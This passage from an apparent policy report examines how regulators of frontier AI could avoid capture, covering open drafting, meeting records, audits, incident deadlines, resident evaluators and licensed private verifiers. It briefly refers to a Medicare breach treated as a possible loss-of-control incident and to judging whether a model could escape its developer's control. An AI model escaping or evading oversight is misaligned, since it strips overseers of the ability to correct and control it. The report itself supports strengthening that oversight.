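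Helping outsiders find things out for themselves has fewer drawbacks. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protection for whistleblowers and a legal safe harbour for outside evaluators, so that researchers who test a model in good faith need not fear a lawsuit from its developer. Neither measure requires the regulator to share anything a company has told it in confidence. But a safe harbour does not help with unreleased models, because outsiders cannot access them.

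### Independent drafters and open records

If industry writes the first draft of a code, the regulator starts from industry's list of problems and solutions, whereas independent drafters can choose their own. The EU's GPAI Code, which had independent chairs, is the closest existing arrangement to independent drafting, although providers had workshops that most other participants could not attend.

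*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more permanent version for safety tests. A vetted body of independent researchers, housed in the AI Act's Scientific Panel or Advisory Forum, would write and update standards for testing models. In their view, a good test has to be sound in its own setting and predict what the model does outside it. Other people should be able to repeat the test and run it on their own computers.

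Repeatable tests help guard against information capture because a regulator that cannot rerun a test has to rely on the developer's account of the result. For a regulator to rerun a test, the developer would have to hand over code and settings that it may regard as secret. Openness can also spoil a test, because questions that leak into a model's training data no longer measure much.

Independent experts are hard to find because so many qualified people have worked for a developer or taken its money. But relaxing the independence requirement also has problems. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that a working group designed together with the companies under review is not independent enough to create a good framework. A sensible compromise would let company engineers give evidence to the drafters in recorded sessions but not vote on the text.

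Everyone should also see the drafts at the same time. The EU took comments on all three drafts of its code, whereas Australia held its only round of public comment before the important redrafts of 2025. Publishing every redraft would have added some weeks to a fourteen-month process, but the delay would have been worthwhile if outsiders had spotted a gap like the one for companion chatbots inside social networks.

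The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, has one of the strictest rules on meetings. In most of its rule-making, anyone who argues a case to officials in private must file a public summary that names the people present, normally within two business days. The European Commission has published records of its managers' meetings with lobbyists, including minutes, since January 2025. That should cover the heads of unit in the AI Office but not the evaluators who work for them. The Commission may withhold the record of a meeting if publishing it could harm an investigation.

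Both rules go much further than Ofcom, which has declined even to list its meetings with technology companies. Publishing a list of dates and names hardly discourages companies from speaking candidly. Publishing summaries discourages them more, because a company may hesitate to describe a weakness in its product if a rival will read about it two days later. There is little evidence on whether publishing records of meetings changes what regulators decide, but the records make it easier to find the link that the test for capture requires.

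### Outside audits and incident reports

Audits and incident reports are meant to reduce the regulator's dependence on what a company chooses to reveal. The table shows how the main American laws and bills stood in early December 2026. California's law and the two others that take effect in January also require developers to publish safety frameworks.

| Law or bill | Status | Who checks the developer |
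|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No outside audit required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No outside audit required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026, revised in November, not law | Licensed private verifiers |
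| MONITOR Act (federal) | Introduced, not law | Private verifiers, with approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft of 2 December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the companies |

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) confirms that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. New York's bill also included annual audits when Bommasani and colleagues described it in June 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry's own practice became law. Companies may have influenced New York's decision to drop the audits, although legislators could also have thought that nobody yet knew how to audit a frontier model.

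California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026 but didn't tell the Australian government until September. A 72-hour limit would have expired by 15 August, and a 15-day limit by 27 August.

But neither deadline helps if the law doesn't cover the incident. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified on that ground. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act's July version lists loss of control without mentioning injury. Even under that version, the report would have gone to officials in Washington, who might not have told the Australian government.

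The reporting deadline also depends on what the company knows. Under the July text, a developer had 72 hours to report an incident once it had facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that never searches may never have to report. A strict deadline could therefore discourage companies from looking. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, identifies a remedy from accounting. Companies would have to keep records as events happen, so that an auditor could see what they knew and when. Engineers may write less frankly if they expect an auditor to read their notes, but requiring companies to log tests and alarms automatically would avoid most of that problem.

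A law that requires a company to be audited normally lets the company choose and pay the auditor. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) did so explicitly. It barred the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the payment could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted records, but the developer could stop it from copying them or even restrict note-taking. A draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to Congress has the same rule on payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

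That rule prevents a crude bargain over one audit, but the auditor will still want the company to hire it again next year. The auditors that companies are choosing under the White House accord will have the same incentive.

Credit rating agencies show how badly assessments can go when the companies being assessed pay for them. Investors paid for bond ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. During the American mortgage boom, a bank could sound out several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable view. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83 per cent of the securities it had given that rating that year.

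The method of payment cannot fully explain the disaster. The agencies also relied on poor models of house prices, and they had rated ordinary company bonds under the same payment system for decades without a comparable failure. Mortgage securities were different because a few banks brought the agencies a large share of the business and because the products were new and hard for anyone else to check, and both conditions also apply to frontier AI.

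The best evidence for a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution.

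The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which one mattered most. Measuring smoke is also far easier than judging whether a model could escape its developer's control. Still, a government could copy the main features by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. The main drawback would be that an assigned auditor might know less about the developer's systems than one the developer had picked. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system, in which a board would assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final law required a study first and the securities regulator never created the board.

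### Government evaluators inside companies

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block dangerous ones. The draft bill has one Republican backer, and most of it would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

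An evaluator working at the company's offices could see test results before anyone edited them and ask engineers about strange ones. That would be a strong protection against information capture. But the evaluator would also spend every working day with the company's staff, and Kwak expects cultural capture under those conditions.

American bank regulators have for decades stationed examiners full time at the largest banks. The New York Fed's 2009 review of its own supervision, which covered such teams, found excessive deference. One staff member told David Beim, who wrote the review, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire people willing to challenge their colleagues, and that managers encourage them to speak.

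The New York Fed later brought in specialist examiners. It stationed one of them, Carmen Segarra, at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed her after seven months. Segarra said managers had pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, so the dispute was never resolved.

Beim relied on interviews held after a crisis, when people look for someone to blame, and did not compare resident examiners with examiners who worked elsewhere. A case at Wells Fargo, whose staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, is better documented. In 2017 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency reviewed its own work there and found that its examiners had known by January 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints over sales incentives, but it found no record that they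 had pursued the complaints. By working inside the bank, the examiners had obtained the information they needed more than six years before the regulator fined it.

One common safeguard is to rotate staff. The Comptroller's office limits its lead examiner at a large bank to about five years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors after at most seven. In 2004 the economist Klaus Abbink tested rotation in a laboratory game where some players could bribe others who acted as officials. Bribes were smaller and bad decisions less common when players changed partners every round than when they kept the same one. Because the game only involved bribery, it is weak evidence of how rotation affects sympathy or shared beliefs.

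Rotating evaluators among developers means they know each developer's systems less well. If an evaluator needs six months to understand a developer's systems, learning takes up a quarter of a two-year posting but only a tenth of a five-year one. Rotation is especially difficult in frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers. An evaluator who moved from evaluating OpenAI to evaluating Anthropic would arrive knowing a direct rival's secrets, so each company might tell evaluators less.

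Another option is to separate gathering information from deciding what to do about it. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve put supervision of the largest banks under a committee run from Washington, which reduced the New York Fed's influence. Resident AI evaluators could similarly report to colleagues who never visit the company and who decide whether to block a model. Decisions would take longer, and the people making them would miss things that only someone on site would notice. But at Wells Fargo, a second team reading the same complaints might have asked why nobody had followed them up. Leaving the decision to others seems better than letting resident staff make it, provided resident staff must pass on raw results as well as their own conclusions.

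### Licensed private verifiers

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set safety outcomes and license private bodies to achieve them, and companies would have to buy oversight from one of these bodies. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a version that would give developers some protection from lawsuits if they passed a private body's checks. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not adopt the idea. Virginia has ordered a study of private verifiers, according to DLA Piper.

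The FRONTIER Act brought the proposal to Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. Its July version worked as follows for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years:

- A new official in the Commerce Department licenses the verifiers, and each developer hires one.
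- The verifier assesses the developer's safety measures at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same moment.
- If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may restrict the model.
- The official writes rules for withdrawing licences, including from verifiers that lose their independence or miss serious failures.

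Sending the report to both at once helps because a developer cannot see the finished version first and ask for gentler wording, though it could still argue with the verifier before the report was finished. The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

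Supporters of private verifiers argue that government cannot yet do the testing itself. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress should not simply fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to run the tests, because the tests do not exist yet. Private verifiers could pay specialists more than the civil service does, and competition might lead them to invent better tests.

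The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, also points out that methods for evaluating severe risks have yet to be developed. But it suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market. The point about numbers seems right, since licensing makes most sense where there are thousands of companies to inspect, as with factories or restaurants.

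The main objection is that verifiers would compete by being lenient. Suppose a critical report gives a verifier a chance k of losing a client whose future fees are worth C. A lenient report costs the verifier nothing unless someone discovers it, in which case the verifier loses its licence, worth L. If p is the chance of discovery, honesty pays when

p ≥ kC/L

Let k be 30 per cent and C be $10 million, so an honest report costs the verifier an expected $3 million. If the verifier has five clients worth $10 million each, its licence is worth $50 million, and a 6 per cent chance of discovery is enough to keep it honest. If it has only one client, its licence is worth $10 million, and the chance of discovery has to be 30 per cent. A market with about five developers would leave many verifiers with only one client.

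Repeating assessments might create a 30 per cent chance of exposing a lenient verifier, whereas disasters are too rare to do so. The July text let the Commerce Department order a new assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If it did so for a third of all reports, and the repeat assessments always exposed leniency, even a verifier with one client would have good reason to be honest. The department would also need officials who could judge the results, and the shortage of such officials is a large part of the case for private verifiers.

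The bill also required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the AI industry. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this as a lesson from finance. The reports could alert Congress to problems in the market but could not withdraw a licence.

Assigning verifiers to developers, as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat, would address the problem more directly. A developer could not dismiss its verifier for a critical report, so k would fall almost to zero and the verifier would be better off reporting honestly even if dishonesty was unlikely to be discovered. But verifiers would no longer compete for clients, so the government would need another way to reward those that developed better tests.
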